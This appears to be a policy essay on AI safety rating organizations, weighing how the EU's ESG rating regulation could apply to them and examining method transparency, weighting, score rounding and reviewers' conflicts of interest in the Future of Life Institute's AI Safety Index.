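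Many safety grades arguably fall within the Regulation's subject matter. One of the six domains of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is "governance and accountability", and harm to users is plausibly a social matter. A rating of a single factor, or of part of one, also counts. But the Regulation's stated aims concern sustainable finance, and a court might hesitate to treat tests for help with biological weapons as a governance factor. The Regulation's list of definitions leaves this unsettled because it does not define social or governance factors.

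The ranking system requirement is easier to meet. According to ESMA's *Defined ranking system* (2026), a rater needs at least two categories in a fixed order, including a highest and a lowest, and can represent them with numbers, letters, colours or other symbols. The Index's A to F scale qualifies. Publishing data without a rating is exempt, so a tracker that only lists companies' safety frameworks should be exempt too. If the tracker marked good frameworks green and bad ones red, those colours might count as a rating.

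Some AI safety ratings may not fit the Regulation's definitions, which require a rule-based method. The Regulation defines an "ESG opinion" as an assessment that follows a rule-based methodology and directly involves an analyst. An "ESG score" also follows rules, but comes from a statistical or algorithmic system without substantial further input from an analyst. SaferAI's researchers scored safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which looks like a rule-based method applied by analysts. The institute averaged the grades from the Index's reviewers by rule, but the reviewers weighed the indicators as they saw fit, so much of the judgement behind those grades was not rule-based.

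The institute could therefore argue that the Index is not an ESG rating. ESMA might reply that the main definition requires only an "established methodology", which the Index has. If the institute's argument succeeded, a rater could avoid the law's requirements by leaving more to its reviewers' discretion, although that would make its grades harder to check.

The rater must also be a legal person that issues ratings on a professional basis, which ESMA's *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) explains as providing them "as a professional or commercial service". Individuals who publish ratings for non-commercial purposes, including academics and journalists, are outside the Regulation. This exclusion would cover Stein-Perlman's unincorporated AI Lab Watch. Whether the Regulation applies to other raters depends mostly on where they are based and who pays them. The three cases below assume that the grade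 meets the definition of an ESG rating.

#### A free index from a US non-profit

The Regulation treats a rater based outside the EU as operating there only if it distributes ratings by subscription or another contract to financial firms, other companies covered by EU accounting or disclosure rules, or public authorities. A US non-profit that puts its index on a public website has no such contracts, so the Regulation does not apply to it, even if many Europeans read the index.

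If the non-profit had a permanent office in Brussels, it might count as established in the EU. Publishing ratings on its website would then be enough to count as operating there. But Article 2 exempts ratings that non-profits publish for non-commercial purposes. The exemption would also cover SaferAI in France, as long as it publishes its ratings for free and for non-commercial purposes.

Recital 23 of the preamble states that non-profits issuing free ratings, though exempt, "should endeavour to integrate the transparency requirements" where applicable. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself, so ESMA could not fine a non-profit for ignoring it. Lawmakers decided not to license unpaid raters but still thought they should explain their methods.

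#### A subscription rating for EU investors

A company that graded frontier developers from A to F and sold the grades to European fund managers would be operating in the EU wherever it was based, and it would plainly be providing a professional service. It would need some form of permission from ESMA.

A rater might try to use one of a few exemptions from the Regulation. One covers private ratings for a single client, but not products for many subscribers. Another lets a non-EU rater serve an EU client who approached it entirely unprompted, provided that no authorized rater offers a substitute. The rater may not do so on a recurring basis, which rules out an ordinary subscription.

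Compliance would be harder for a small company based outside the EU. A small company in Paris could register under the temporary regime in Article 5 and postpone most of the duties. That regime is open only to raters established in the EU, so a similar company in San Francisco would probably have to seek recognition, appoint a legal representative in the EU and comply with the full Regulation. If it sold its grades without permission, ESMA could fine it and order it to stop.

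#### An EU non-profit that charges rated firms

Non-profits lose their exemption if they charge companies to report data or receive a rating through their platform, or charge users for access to information about ratings. An EU non-profit that charged Mistral for a rating would therefore need authorization, or registration if it was small enough, even if anyone could read the rating for free.

Donations are harder to classify. A developer might give a large grant to a non-profit that rates it for free. The grant would create much the same temptation as a fee, but it does not obviously count as a charge for the rating. ESMA might argue that the rating no longer served a non-commercial purpose, but the text does not make this clear. A rater that relied on the exemption while taking such money should explain this to its readers, even if ESMA did not require it to.

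### How far the comparison with finance goes

IOSCO's complaints about ESG raters also apply to AI safety raters. AI safety raters measure different things from one another, as their conflicting ranks for Meta and Google DeepMind showed. Better communication might narrow disagreements like Mistral's dispute with the Future of Life Institute over open models. Both kinds of rating also fill a gap left by companies that do not disclose comparable information. These problems come from grading complicated organizations with incomplete evidence, and they would exist even if nobody used the grades to invest.

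Investors are central to the case for a supervisor, however. Banks, insurers and fund managers often use ESG ratings in their decisions. The European Union notes that signatories to the UN-supported Principles for Responsible Investment manage more than €120 trillion. A misleading ESG rating can therefore misdirect a great deal of money, including the savings of people who have never heard of the rater. Investors show little sign so far of using AI safety grades in this way. They could start, since Meta, Alibaba and Google's parent company already trade on stock exchanges, but that possibility is a weak reason to license raters now.

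ESG raters earn money from investors, rated companies or both, while the main raters of AI developers charge neither readers nor companies. Rules aimed at fees would therefore miss most of the reasons these raters might be biased. A non-profit can still depend on a donor with strong views about AI, or employ someone who used to work for a company it grades. Raters should disclose such ties, but ESMA's long experience with paid ratings is less useful for judging them.

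The small size of the field is another reason to be careful. ESMA recovers its costs through fees based on raters' turnover, and organizations that publish for free have little or no turnover from ratings. Investors would still have plenty of choice if compliance costs drove out one of 160 ESG raters, but only a handful of organizations grade frontier developers on safety, and losing one or two would remove much of the outside criticism. Article 28 would not prevent this, because a rater that is free to publish any grade may still be unable to afford compliance.

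For these reasons, the EU's treatment of free non-profit ratings seems a better model for most AI safety raters than its treatment of commercial ones. The EU does not license or supervise the non-profits that publish free ratings, but it expects them to be open about their methods. Some duties may be easier for AI safety raters than for ESG raters. The Future of Life Institute, for example, could send all nine companies their evidence sheets before publication without a compliance department like a global ratings firm's.

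## What a rater must publish about its method

The EU expects even unpaid ESG raters to be open about their methods, but openness comes in degrees. A rater might publish:

- its indicators, meaning the list of things it looks at;
- the scoring rule for each indicator, meaning what evidence earns which mark;
- its weights and its rule for combining marks into a grade, including how it rounds;
- the evidence it collected on each company;
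- enough of its working for an outsider to reproduce the grade.

Readers can see from the indicators what a grade covers. The scoring rules let them work out how a new fact should change the grade, and the weights let them see how it would change if they had different priorities. The evidence lets them check facts. Reproducing a grade requires the most material, but it can also reveal mistakes that nobody was looking for.

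Raters easily overlook the part of the scoring rule that covers missing evidence. In the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute reports that its reviewers disagreed about this when they graded governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. All three companies received an F. If the rule were published, readers would know whether that F reflects bad conduct or a lack of evidence.

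### What EU law requires of ESG raters

Article 23 of the EU's ESG rating regulation requires a rater to describe its methods, models and key assumptions in a separate section of its website. The rater must publish most of this by the time it starts issuing ratings. Annex III lists 17 items to disclose to the public, including the aim of the rating, the sources of data, any use of AI in collecting data or rating companies, the limits of the method and the main risks of conflicts of interest. The rater must also disclose whether its scale is absolute or relative. This would matter for AI safety too, because an F could mean either that a company fell short of a standard or only that others did better.

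Under Article 24, the European Union also requires raters to give rating users and rated companies the main indicators for each factor, the weighting method and any known shortcomings. If nobody requested the rating, the rater must say so prominently and add whether the company knew about the rating and took part, and whether the rater had access to the company's managers and internal documents. Readers of a news story could learn a good deal about the evidence behind Mistral's F from a similar two-line note beside it.

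A rater that issues a combined rating must publish the weights of the three main factors, but it only has to disclose the weighting within each factor to users and rated companies. Under Article 18, raters must keep records for at least five years in a form that makes it possible to "replicate and fully understand" each rating. They do not have to publish those records, so reproducing a rating is left to the supervisor.

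Lawmakers left the details to ESMA, which could specify the items in Annex III but not add to them. It consulted the public in May and June 2025, and 48 respondents commented on disclosure. Many wanted more detail, for example on how raters verify information, and many others wanted less. ESMA's *Technical Standards under the Regulation on the transparency and integrity* (2025) sets out the resulting compromise. Raters must explain what each rating category means, how they deal with the companies they rate and what changed in the latest update of the method. They must present the public items in a fixed order so people can compare raters.

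ESMA made several other concessions. It dropped a requirement to publish how a rater estimates missing data, and it declined to ask for more detail on weights, citing the need to reduce burdens. Annex III requires raters that assess both the risks a company faces and its impact on the world to disclose the proportion of each, but ESMA decided that a description would be enough, without a number. A reader may therefore learn that a rater considers both without learning which counts more toward the grade.

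The European Commission adopted ESMA's draft almost unchanged in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 21.4.2026 supplementing Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2026). The regulation is now Delegated Regulation 2026/871, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

An exception in Article 15 to all of these duties lets a rater withhold know-how, intellectual property or the results of innovation if they qualify as trade secrets. Several raters told ESMA they were worried about proprietary information, and some respondents wanted to keep even the industry classifications they use from the public. ESMA replied that the exception covers every disclosure item in the law and in its standards, but that it still expects "meaningful disclosures" that let users compare ratings and understand their limits. It did not explain what happens when a rater cannot make such disclosures without revealing trade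 secrets. The exception could turn out to be narrow or very wide, and there has not been time for a case to test it.

AI safety raters that publish for free have a weak claim to a trade-secret exception. EU law protects trade secrets because they have commercial value, and a non-profit that gives its grades away has no sales to lose if somebody copies its scoring rules. A company that sold safety grades to investors would have a better claim, but it should at least disclose which parts of its method it withholds, so that buyers know what they cannot check.

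### How open the AI safety raters are

The Stanford transparency index probably has the simplest scoring system. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company gets one point for each yes. Anyone who thinks a company deserved a yes on some indicator knows that the change would add one point to its score. But someone still has to decide how much a company must disclose to earn a yes, and counting every indicator equally is also a choice of weights, since it treats a minor disclosure as equal to a major one.

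SaferAI's weights are fixed, so its researchers use judgment only in marking each of the 65 criteria. Two people who give the same marks will get the same total.

The Index is very open about some things and closed about others. The Future of Life Institute describes all 37 indicators and explains why it included each one. It publishes the evidence it gave reviewers, with links to sources, and the companies' full survey answers. Readers can look up what the institute found about Meta's whistleblowing policy, for example. The reviewers also received grading scales based on absolute standards of performance. Even so, the institute acknowledges an "inherent tension" between letting reviewers weigh the indicators as they see fit and keeping grades consistent.

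Military use of AI, one of the two indicators new to this edition, seems to be an example of that tension. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had all reversed earlier bans on military use, and that xAI and Mistral were actively seeking defence work. Yet it reports that reviewers "weighed this explicitly only for Anthropic". They may have considered it for the others without saying so. If they didn't, the indicator counted against Anthropic but not against its competitors. Nobody outside the panel can find out which of these happened.

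SaferAI and the institute also provide a rough comparison of fixed and discretionary weights, because the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks. SaferAI's researchers narrowly preferred Meta's framework to Google DeepMind's in 2025, while the institute's reviewers put Google DeepMind ahead in 2026, with a C to Meta's C-. Both companies had updated their frameworks, so Google DeepMind may have improved more. The institute's reviewers may also have had different priorities from SaferAI's researchers. With fixed weights and published marks, a reader could separate these explanations by comparing the two sets of marks, but the institute's marks are missing.

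### Recomputing the Summer 2026 scores

An outsider should be able to check the last step of the Index, in which the institute averages six domain scores into an overall score, even without the reviewers' individual grades. On the institute's grade-point scale, a B+ is 3.3 and each grade below it is 0.3 or 0.4 lower, down to 0.7 for a D-. An F is 0.

Anthropic received a C+ for risk assessment, a B- for current harms, a B- for safety frameworks, a D+ for existential safety, a B for governance and a B+ for information sharing. The average is

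(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 15.3 / 6 = 2.55.

The institute published a score of 2.66. The same calculation gives OpenAI 2.10 instead of the published 2.28, and Meta 1.05 instead of 1.32. All nine published scores are higher than the average of that company's letter grades.

The likely explanation is rounding. The institute presumably averaged the exact domain scores and converted them to letters only for display. If it had converted each score to the nearest letter, the exact score could exceed the letter's value by at most half the distance to the next letter. If it rounded down, so that anything from 2.3 to just under 2.7 became a C+, the exact score could be almost as high as the next letter. Each rule therefore implies a ceiling for a company's overall score:

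| Company | Average of letters | Published score | Ceiling, nearest letter | Ceiling, rounding down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.66 | 2.73 | 2.90 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | 2.28 | 2.45 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.27 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.47 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 1.07 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
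| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.75 |

Rounding to the nearest letter cannot explain the scores of Meta and Z.ai, which are higher than that method allows. It could explain OpenAI's score only if all six of its domain scores were at the top of their ranges. Rounding down fits all nine companies' scores and the way the institute turned overall scores into letters. This is good evidence that the institute rounds down, but not proof, because another way of averaging the reviewers' grades might produce similar numbers.

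Rounding scores down to letter grades is acceptable, but it hides more than one might expect. Anthropic's six letters are compatible with any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90, so a reader with only the letters could not tell whether its overall grade should be a C+ or a B-. Alibaba Cloud has the same letters as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in governance (a D- against an F), yet Z.ai ranks one place higher, by a hundredth of a point. Z.ai must have scored higher in some of the domains where they share a letter, but readers cannot see which.

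An F leaves out the most information, because it covers every score from 0 to just under 0.7. Mistral has five Fs and a D-. For its overall score to reach 0.33, its exact scores in the five failed domains must average about 0.2, assuming the institute rounded down. So at least one reviewer gave Mistral a grade above F in at least one of those domains. That might be useful to the company and to readers who would otherwise assume the five Fs were unanimous.

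The institute could show how its letter grades correspond to its scores by publishing its rounding rule and the exact scores of the nine companies in six domains. These 54 numbers would fit in the table it already prints. To check the domain scores, readers would also need the number of reviewers in each domain and each reviewer's grades, which could be published without names. To understand why the reviewers gave those grades, readers would need their reasons. The institute quotes many of the reviewers' written comments, but it chose the excerpts, and it could publish the rest.

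ESMA's standards require raters to explain how to interpret their categories but not to provide a worked example. One respondent had objected that an example could be misleading and overly simple. For AI safety raters, a full calculation for one real company seems well worth the space. It would have made this exercise unnecessary, and anyone preparing it would probably have noticed the two different overall grades for OpenAI.

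### When the weights decide the order

Weights matter most when companies are good at different things. Suppose a rater scores two invented companies, Alder and Birch, out of 100 on how well they test their models and on the quality of their written safety frameworks.

| | Testing | Framework | Total if testing counts 60% | Total if testing counts 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 80 | 40 | 64 | 56 |
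| Birch | 50 | 70 | 58 | 62 |

Alder wins if testing counts for 60% of the total, and Birch wins if it counts for 40%. At equal weights, both companies score 60. Either weighting is easy to defend, because testing is something a company has actually done, while a framework commits it to future action that outsiders can hold it to. A headline that Alder is safer than Birch would therefore reflect the rater's choice of weights as much as anything the companies did.

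Z.ai and xAI are such a pair in the Summer 2026 Index. They have the same letters in three domains. xAI is ahead in risk assessment (D- to F) and safety frameworks (D to D-), and Z.ai is well ahead in current harms (C- to F). With equal weights, Z.ai's letters average 0.57 and xAI's average 0.45. A rater that cared most about how companies prepare for serious risks might give risk assessment and safety frameworks a quarter of the total each and the other four domains an eighth each. xAI would then lead by 0.55 to 0.51. The exact domain scores might change this result, which is another reason to publish them.

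The top of the table is much more robust. Anthropic's letter grades equal or beat OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's equal or beat Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's equal or beat Meta's, so no weighting of the letter grades could reverse the order of any two of these companies. However, the institute says OpenAI leads in risk assessment, where OpenAI and Anthropic both have a C+, so a rater that gave that domain almost all the weight might put OpenAI first. Mistral is likewise last or joint last in every domain. Anyone who doubts the institute's weights can therefore still rely on most of its ranking.

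Raters could run this test themselves and report which rankings change under other reasonable weights. This would be especially helpful for the Index, because its equal weighting of domains has side effects that few readers would notice. Information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four, so if reviewers treated the indicators within a domain alike, each existential safety indicator would count two and a half times as much as each information sharing indicator.

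### What openness can and cannot fix

*Aggregate Confusion*, by Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, traces ESG raters' disagreement about the same companies to three sources. Raters may cover different subjects (scope), assess the same subject in different ways (measurement), or differ on how much each subject matters (weight). The paper found that measurement contributed the most and weight the least.

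If AI safety raters resemble the ESG raters in the paper, publishing weights alone would not explain most of their disagreements. The two groups may differ, because the ESG raters cover companies across the whole economy and the AI raters cover about a dozen in one industry. SaferAI, the Stanford index and the Future of Life Institute do differ widely in scope.

Disclosure lets readers handle differences in scope and weight themselves, without the rater changing its method. Readers who see that a rating covers only written frameworks can look elsewhere for evidence of what companies do, and readers who dislike the weights can apply their own if the rater publishes the scores.

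Disagreements about measurement are harder to resolve. If one rater finds that a company protects whistleblowers well and another finds that it doesn't, publishing both methods will show where they disagree but not who is right. The raters may have used different evidence or interpreted it more or less strictly. A rater can at least have two people grade the same evidence separately and publish how often they agreed, which shows how much its marks depend on who awards them. If the two graders often disagree on an indicator, its scoring rule probably needs work.

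Publishing a method, however fully, cannot supply evidence that companies withhold. For example, the Future of Life Institute cannot assess how much developers spend on protecting their models from theft, because developers rarely disclose it, so it looks at how they assess cybersecurity risks instead. Readers who know about this substitution can allow for it, but only an audit could reveal the actual spending. Publishing a method also does not make it good, since a rater could meet every requirement of Annex III and still use indicators that have little to do with safety.

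### Would companies game an open method?

A company that knows exactly what earns points can tailor its actions to the scoring. One respondent to ESMA's consultation warned that too much transparency about methods could lead companies to game ESG ratings, and frontier developers have plenty of staff who could do the same with safety grades. Some indicators in the Index are easy to game because a company can earn credit for answering the survey, signing a voluntary commitment or publishing a policy without necessarily changing anything else.

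A developer that games an indicator is often doing what the rater wanted. For example, it might start paying outsiders to report dangerous flaws, even if only to raise its grade. Gaming is a problem when a company can score well on an indicator without adopting the safety practice it is meant to measure. Keeping the method secret is a poor remedy, because a large developer can work out roughly what a rater rewards by comparing a few years of grades. Smaller companies and ordinary readers would find that much harder.

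Raters do better to pair an easy indicator with one that is hard to fake. The Future of Life Institute does this for whistleblowing by considering both the quality of a company's policy and the company's record. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Publishing both indicators does little to help a company cheat, since it can improve its record only by behaving better for some time.

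The objection is sound for tests whose answers a company could learn in advance. A developer could train its model to do well on a benchmark's published questions without making it any safer in use, so a rater, or whoever runs the benchmark, is right to keep some questions private. It can still publish what the test measures, how it scores the answers and, once it has retired a set of questions, the questions themselves.

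### Can experts explain their judgement?

There is a serious argument for the institute's choice to let reviewers weigh the evidence as they see fit. Under fixed weights, a company could make up for one reckless decision by collecting points for a dozen minor good practices, even though any sensible expert would see that the decision mattered more than all of them combined. New kinds of evidence also appear faster than a rater can write rules for them. A panel that includes Stuart Russell presumably also knows things about AI safety that nobody has put in a checklist.

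All of this supports using experts, but much less of it supports keeping their grades private. Reviewers can explain a judgement afterwards even if no rule could have produced it, much as judges give reasons for criminal sentences that no formula dictates. A reviewer who gave a company a D because of one reckless decision can say so in one line, so that readers who disagree know what they are disputing.

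The Index also relies less on expert judgement than it appears to, because the institute averages the domain grades. A reviewer can let one terrible fact outweigh everything else within a domain, but not across domains. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing makes up for much of its D+ for existential safety, whether or not any reviewer thinks it should. If the reason for using expert judgement is that some failures should not average out, the institute could also ask each reviewer for an overall grade and publish both results.

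The case for confidentiality is strongest in domains that only two or three reviewers graded, because people who know the field might guess who gave which grade even without names. For those domains, the institute could publish only the gap between the highest and lowest grades.

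## Which conflicts of interest a rater must disclose or avoid

Even a rater that publishes its whole method has to make judgements, so readers need to know about any conflict of interest that might influence those judgements or appear to. Appearances matter because outsiders cannot see why a reviewer chose a C over a B, and the reviewer may not notice the influence.

### Interests and opinions

A useful test for a conflict of interest is whether a rater would benefit from a particular grade even if the grade were wrong. A reviewer who owns shares in OpenAI, for example, would gain from a good grade for OpenAI whatever the evidence showed. People who grade AI developers usually have strong opinions about AI, but an opinion is not in itself a conflict of interest. A reviewer who believes that advanced AI could cause human extinction may grade harshly, but better evidence could change the reviewer's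 mind.

Rated firms have a reason to treat concern about extreme risks as a conflict of interest. If that concern disqualified reviewers, most of the people who study those risks could not serve, and developers would face a panel chosen for its lack of concern.

Campaigning organizations are harder to classify. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation, and good grades would weaken its case and perhaps its fundraising, so it has some interest in low ones. An environmental group that grades oil companies has the same interest, and few people would want to stop it from publishing, but it should mention its campaigns beside the grades. The Index's opening page describes the Future of Life Institute as an "independent nonprofit" that aims to reduce large-scale risks, and does not mention that it campaigns for new laws. The omission matters because one of the Index's indicators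 covers how companies try to influence AI safety legislation.

The conflicts that call for more than a mention fall into five kinds:

- **Payment:** The rated firm gives the rater fees, grants or free services.
- **Consulting:** The rater, or a company related to it, sells advice to the rated firm.
- **Personal ties:** Someone who helps decide the grade owns shares in the rated firm, used to work there or hopes to.
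- **Funders with a stake:** A donor to the rater, or one of its owners, has money in a rated firm or in one of its competitors.
- **Self-review:** The rater grades how a company responded to the rater's own work, such as a survey or a petition.

### Evidence that conflicts change ratings

Some of the best evidence on conflicts of interest comes from ESG ratings. Around 2019, the credit rating companies Moody's and S&P each bought an ESG rater. Many of the companies these raters covered were already paying the new owners for credit ratings, which gave the raters a reason to favor those companies. *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) found that after the purchases, the raters gave higher ESG ratings to their new owners' existing clients, especially those that did more business with the owners. These clients' ratings also became less informative about later ESG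 news, which suggests that the higher ratings did not reflect real improvements.

Those clients could benefit without paying for their ESG ratings, because their tie was to the rater's parent company. Shared investors may have a similar effect. Tang, Yan and Yao found in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* that companies received higher ratings from a rater when the two had a large shareholder in common. A rater can therefore refuse all fees from the companies it grades and still have a conflict worth disclosing.

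The World Bank's *Doing Business* report, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, shows what can happen when a rater needs something from those it ranks. In 2021 WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank had hired to investigate data irregularities, reported that staff had changed China's figures for the 2018 edition under pressure from the Bank's leadership. The changes raised China's rank from 85th to 78th. At the time, the Bank was asking its member countries, including China, for more capital. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, denied putting improper pressure on staff. The Bank also sold governments advice on improving their business rules, and a panel of outside economists recommended that it stop selling help with raising a country's score. The Bank discontinued the report in September 2021.

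The best-known case in AI concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organization Epoch AI released in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed this only on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI later said that the agreement with OpenAI had restricted disclosure until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder.

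Epoch AI also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some problems back from OpenAI as a check. The late disclosure doesn't show that the score was inflated, but for a month, people who used or worked on the benchmark didn't know something that most of them would have considered important. A rater should never sign a contract that stops it from naming who pays for its work.

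### Disclosure, recusal and prohibition

Disclosure makes a conflict known to readers but leaves it in place. Recusal keeps the person with the conflict out of the decision. Prohibition forbids the tie that creates the conflict, whoever makes the decision.

Disclosure is the easiest of these remedies, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of the coins in a jar they had seen only briefly from a distance, using suggestions from advisers who had seen it up close. When the advisers earned more for accurate estimates, their suggestions averaged about $16. When they earned more for high estimates, the average rose to about $20, and when the estimators were also told about this incentive, it rose to about $24. The estimators who were told discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than those who were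 not told.

The researchers suggested that the advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, or may have felt that the warning gave them permission to exaggerate. A rater could feel the same permission if it treats a line about its funding as enough. Exaggerating to offset a discount seems less likely with safety grades, because a rater has to defend them in public against its own evidence. Later experiments by Sah and Loewenstein were more encouraging, since advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict often avoided it when they knew they would have to disclose it.

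Readers also seldom know how much to discount a grade when a conflict is disclosed. Someone who learns that a reviewer used to work at Google cannot tell whether to raise or lower Google DeepMind's grade, because former employees may be loyal or bitter. A rater should therefore remove the conflicts it easily can and disclose the rest.

Recusal can distort comparisons between companies when the panel is small. Suppose one reviewer gives two companies a B, another gives both a C, and the strictest gives both a D. Both companies average 2.0, a C. If the strictest reviewer recuses herself from grading one company, its average rises to 2.5, a C+, although no reviewer thinks it is better than the other. The rater can avoid this by having her sit out the whole domain, or by publishing the result with and without her grades.

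### The EU's rules for ESG raters

The European Union combines all three remedies. Article 16 of its ESG rating regulation prohibits a rater from consulting for investors or companies, issuing credit ratings, or auditing accounts. A rater may offer investment, banking or insurance services only if it keeps them separate from its ratings, and may provide benchmarks (in finance, indices that investors use to measure performance) only if ESMA approves its safeguards. The ban on consulting has no such exception. A rater may offer other services only if they create no risk of a conflict.

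Under Article 17, analysts may not help to rate a company if they own its shares, except through a diversified fund. They also may not help if, in the past year, they have had a job, business dealings or another relationship with the company that people might generally perceive as a conflict. They may not negotiate fees with rated companies or accept gifts from anyone the rater does business with.

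The article also requires analysts to wait nine months after rating a company before taking a senior management post there. If an analyst joins a rated company in any role within a year of leaving the rater, the rater must check for conflicts in the analyst's relevant work from the year before the departure.

Article 25 requires a rater to look for potential conflicts at least once a year, have a policy for handling them and disclose all of them to ESMA. If safeguards fail, ESMA must require the rater to resolve the conflict, and can order it to end the relationship or stop issuing ratings. The article covers conflicts arising from a rater's owners and other companies in its group. This matters because Article 16 applies to the rater itself, so an ESG rater and a credit rating agency can still share a parent company, as in the cases that Li, Lou and Zhang studied. Article 26 bars a rater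 from paying or evaluating its staff in ways that create conflicts, and requires its management to approve each rating before release.

Commercial raters give most of the details of their conflicts of interest to ESMA and tell the public only about the main risks. This makes sense when a supervisor can read the full list and act on it. Non-profits that publish free ratings are outside the Regulation and have no supervisor, so they would have to give their readers more detail than the EU requires commercial raters to publish.

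### Which of these rules suit AI safety raters

A rater that helped a developer write its safety framework would be grading its own advice, and would find it awkward to give the framework a low grade. A ban on consulting would be only a small burden on the main AI safety raters. They could still answer a developer's questions about their published criteria, since any company can ask them.

Raters can also easily avoid payment, although it can take less obvious forms than a fee. One ESG rater told IOSCO that companies do not pay for their ratings but can subscribe to the ratings product to compare themselves with their peers. For an AI safety rater, the equivalent might be free use of a developer's models. A rater that needs this to run tests can reasonably accept it, but should disclose it and not depend on it for anything else.

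The EU's rule on shares needs more attention in AI than its one-year limit on past jobs. Someone who left OpenAI or Anthropic three years ago may still hold shares from that time, perhaps worth more than everything else they own. The time limit would no longer apply, but they would still have a strong financial interest in the company. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, so shares in either company are also an indirect stake in Anthropic. A grader with a large holding in either should disclose it and take no part in grading Anthropic.

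The nine-month wait would be hard to impose on volunteers. A professor who spends a few evenings grading companies is unlikely to accept limits on her next job, and the rater has no salary to offer in exchange. Instead of imposing a wait, the rater could reasonably review her grades if she joins a rated firm. It could then add a note to the edition she worked on and publish what the grades would have been without hers.

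### The Index's panel

The Future of Life Institute says it chose the Summer 2026 Index's seven reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". Neither its account of the method nor the reviewers' biographies explains what counted as a conflict or includes declarations from the reviewers. Readers therefore have to rely on the institute's own word, which is weak evidence on this question.

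The biographies list posts and honours, but they don't cover shares in rated firms, or advisory fees and research grants from them. According to his biography, Robert Trager "regularly advises government and industry leaders". Readers cannot tell whether those industry leaders work for any of the nine companies in the Index, or whether he is paid for the advice.

Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. In 2024 Encode filed a court brief supporting Elon Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's change of corporate structure, and in 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed the group. The brief only expressed an opinion, but the subpoena drew Encode into a legal dispute with a company the Index grades. The Index also has an indicator on company structure, the subject of the brief. Nothing suggests that Revanur graded OpenAI unfairly,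 but a reasonable outsider might wonder whether she did, so she should disclose the dispute and leave the governance domain to other reviewers. She may already have left it to them, but the institute does not publish which reviewers graded which domains.

The institute's leaders should declare their interests, as should the panel, because the institute's staff choose the indicators and collect the evidence. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021, and Anthropic has the highest grade in the Index. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015 and later founded xAI, which has an F. Musk's donation evidently did not get xAI a good grade, and Tallinn may have no say in the Index. But the Index's account of its method mentions neither man. The institute could address Tallinn's case in two sentences, stating whether he still has a stake in Anthropic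 and whether he plays any part in the Index.

The institute's survey questions about companies' ties to their outside evaluators are already a good template for declarations. OpenAI answered that METR and the American and British government institutes that test AI models had no financial or governance ties to it and did not depend on it commercially. For Irregular, Apollo and SecureBio, it ruled out only governance ties, which implies that it has some financial relationship with them. It also said it gives evaluators free credits for using its models. Google DeepMind said it pays its evaluators, but never on condition that they reach a particular conclusion. The published table has no answer from Anthropic or Meta, although both had named outside evaluators.

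Each reviewer could answer the same questions about the nine companies in a few lines. Reviewers with no ties should say so, because readers could take a blank answer to mean that nobody asked.

### Two indicators on the institute's own work

Two of the Index's 37 indicators measure how companies responded to the institute itself. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other records whether it has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

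The Index describes the statement as an open letter backed by a broad coalition, but does not name the organizer in that description. The Future of Life Institute organized it, as Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on the day the statement was released. The institute openly states its role elsewhere, including in a press release on its website, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which announced that the institute had launched the initiative. Readers of the Index needed this information beside the indicator.

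The companies responded as follows:

| Company | Answered the survey | Endorsed the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Six staff, no leaders |
| OpenAI | Yes | Four staff, no leaders |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Five staff, no leaders |
| Meta | Yes | Nobody |
| Z.ai | Yes | Chief executive |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Nobody |
| xAI | No | Nobody |
| DeepSeek | No | Nobody |
| Mistral | No | Nobody |

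Both indicators belong to the information sharing domain, which has ten indicators and makes up a sixth of the overall score. The reviewers were free to ignore either of them. But if they gave all ten equal weight, each would count for a sixtieth of the overall score, and raising one from an F to an A would add about 0.07 points (4/60).

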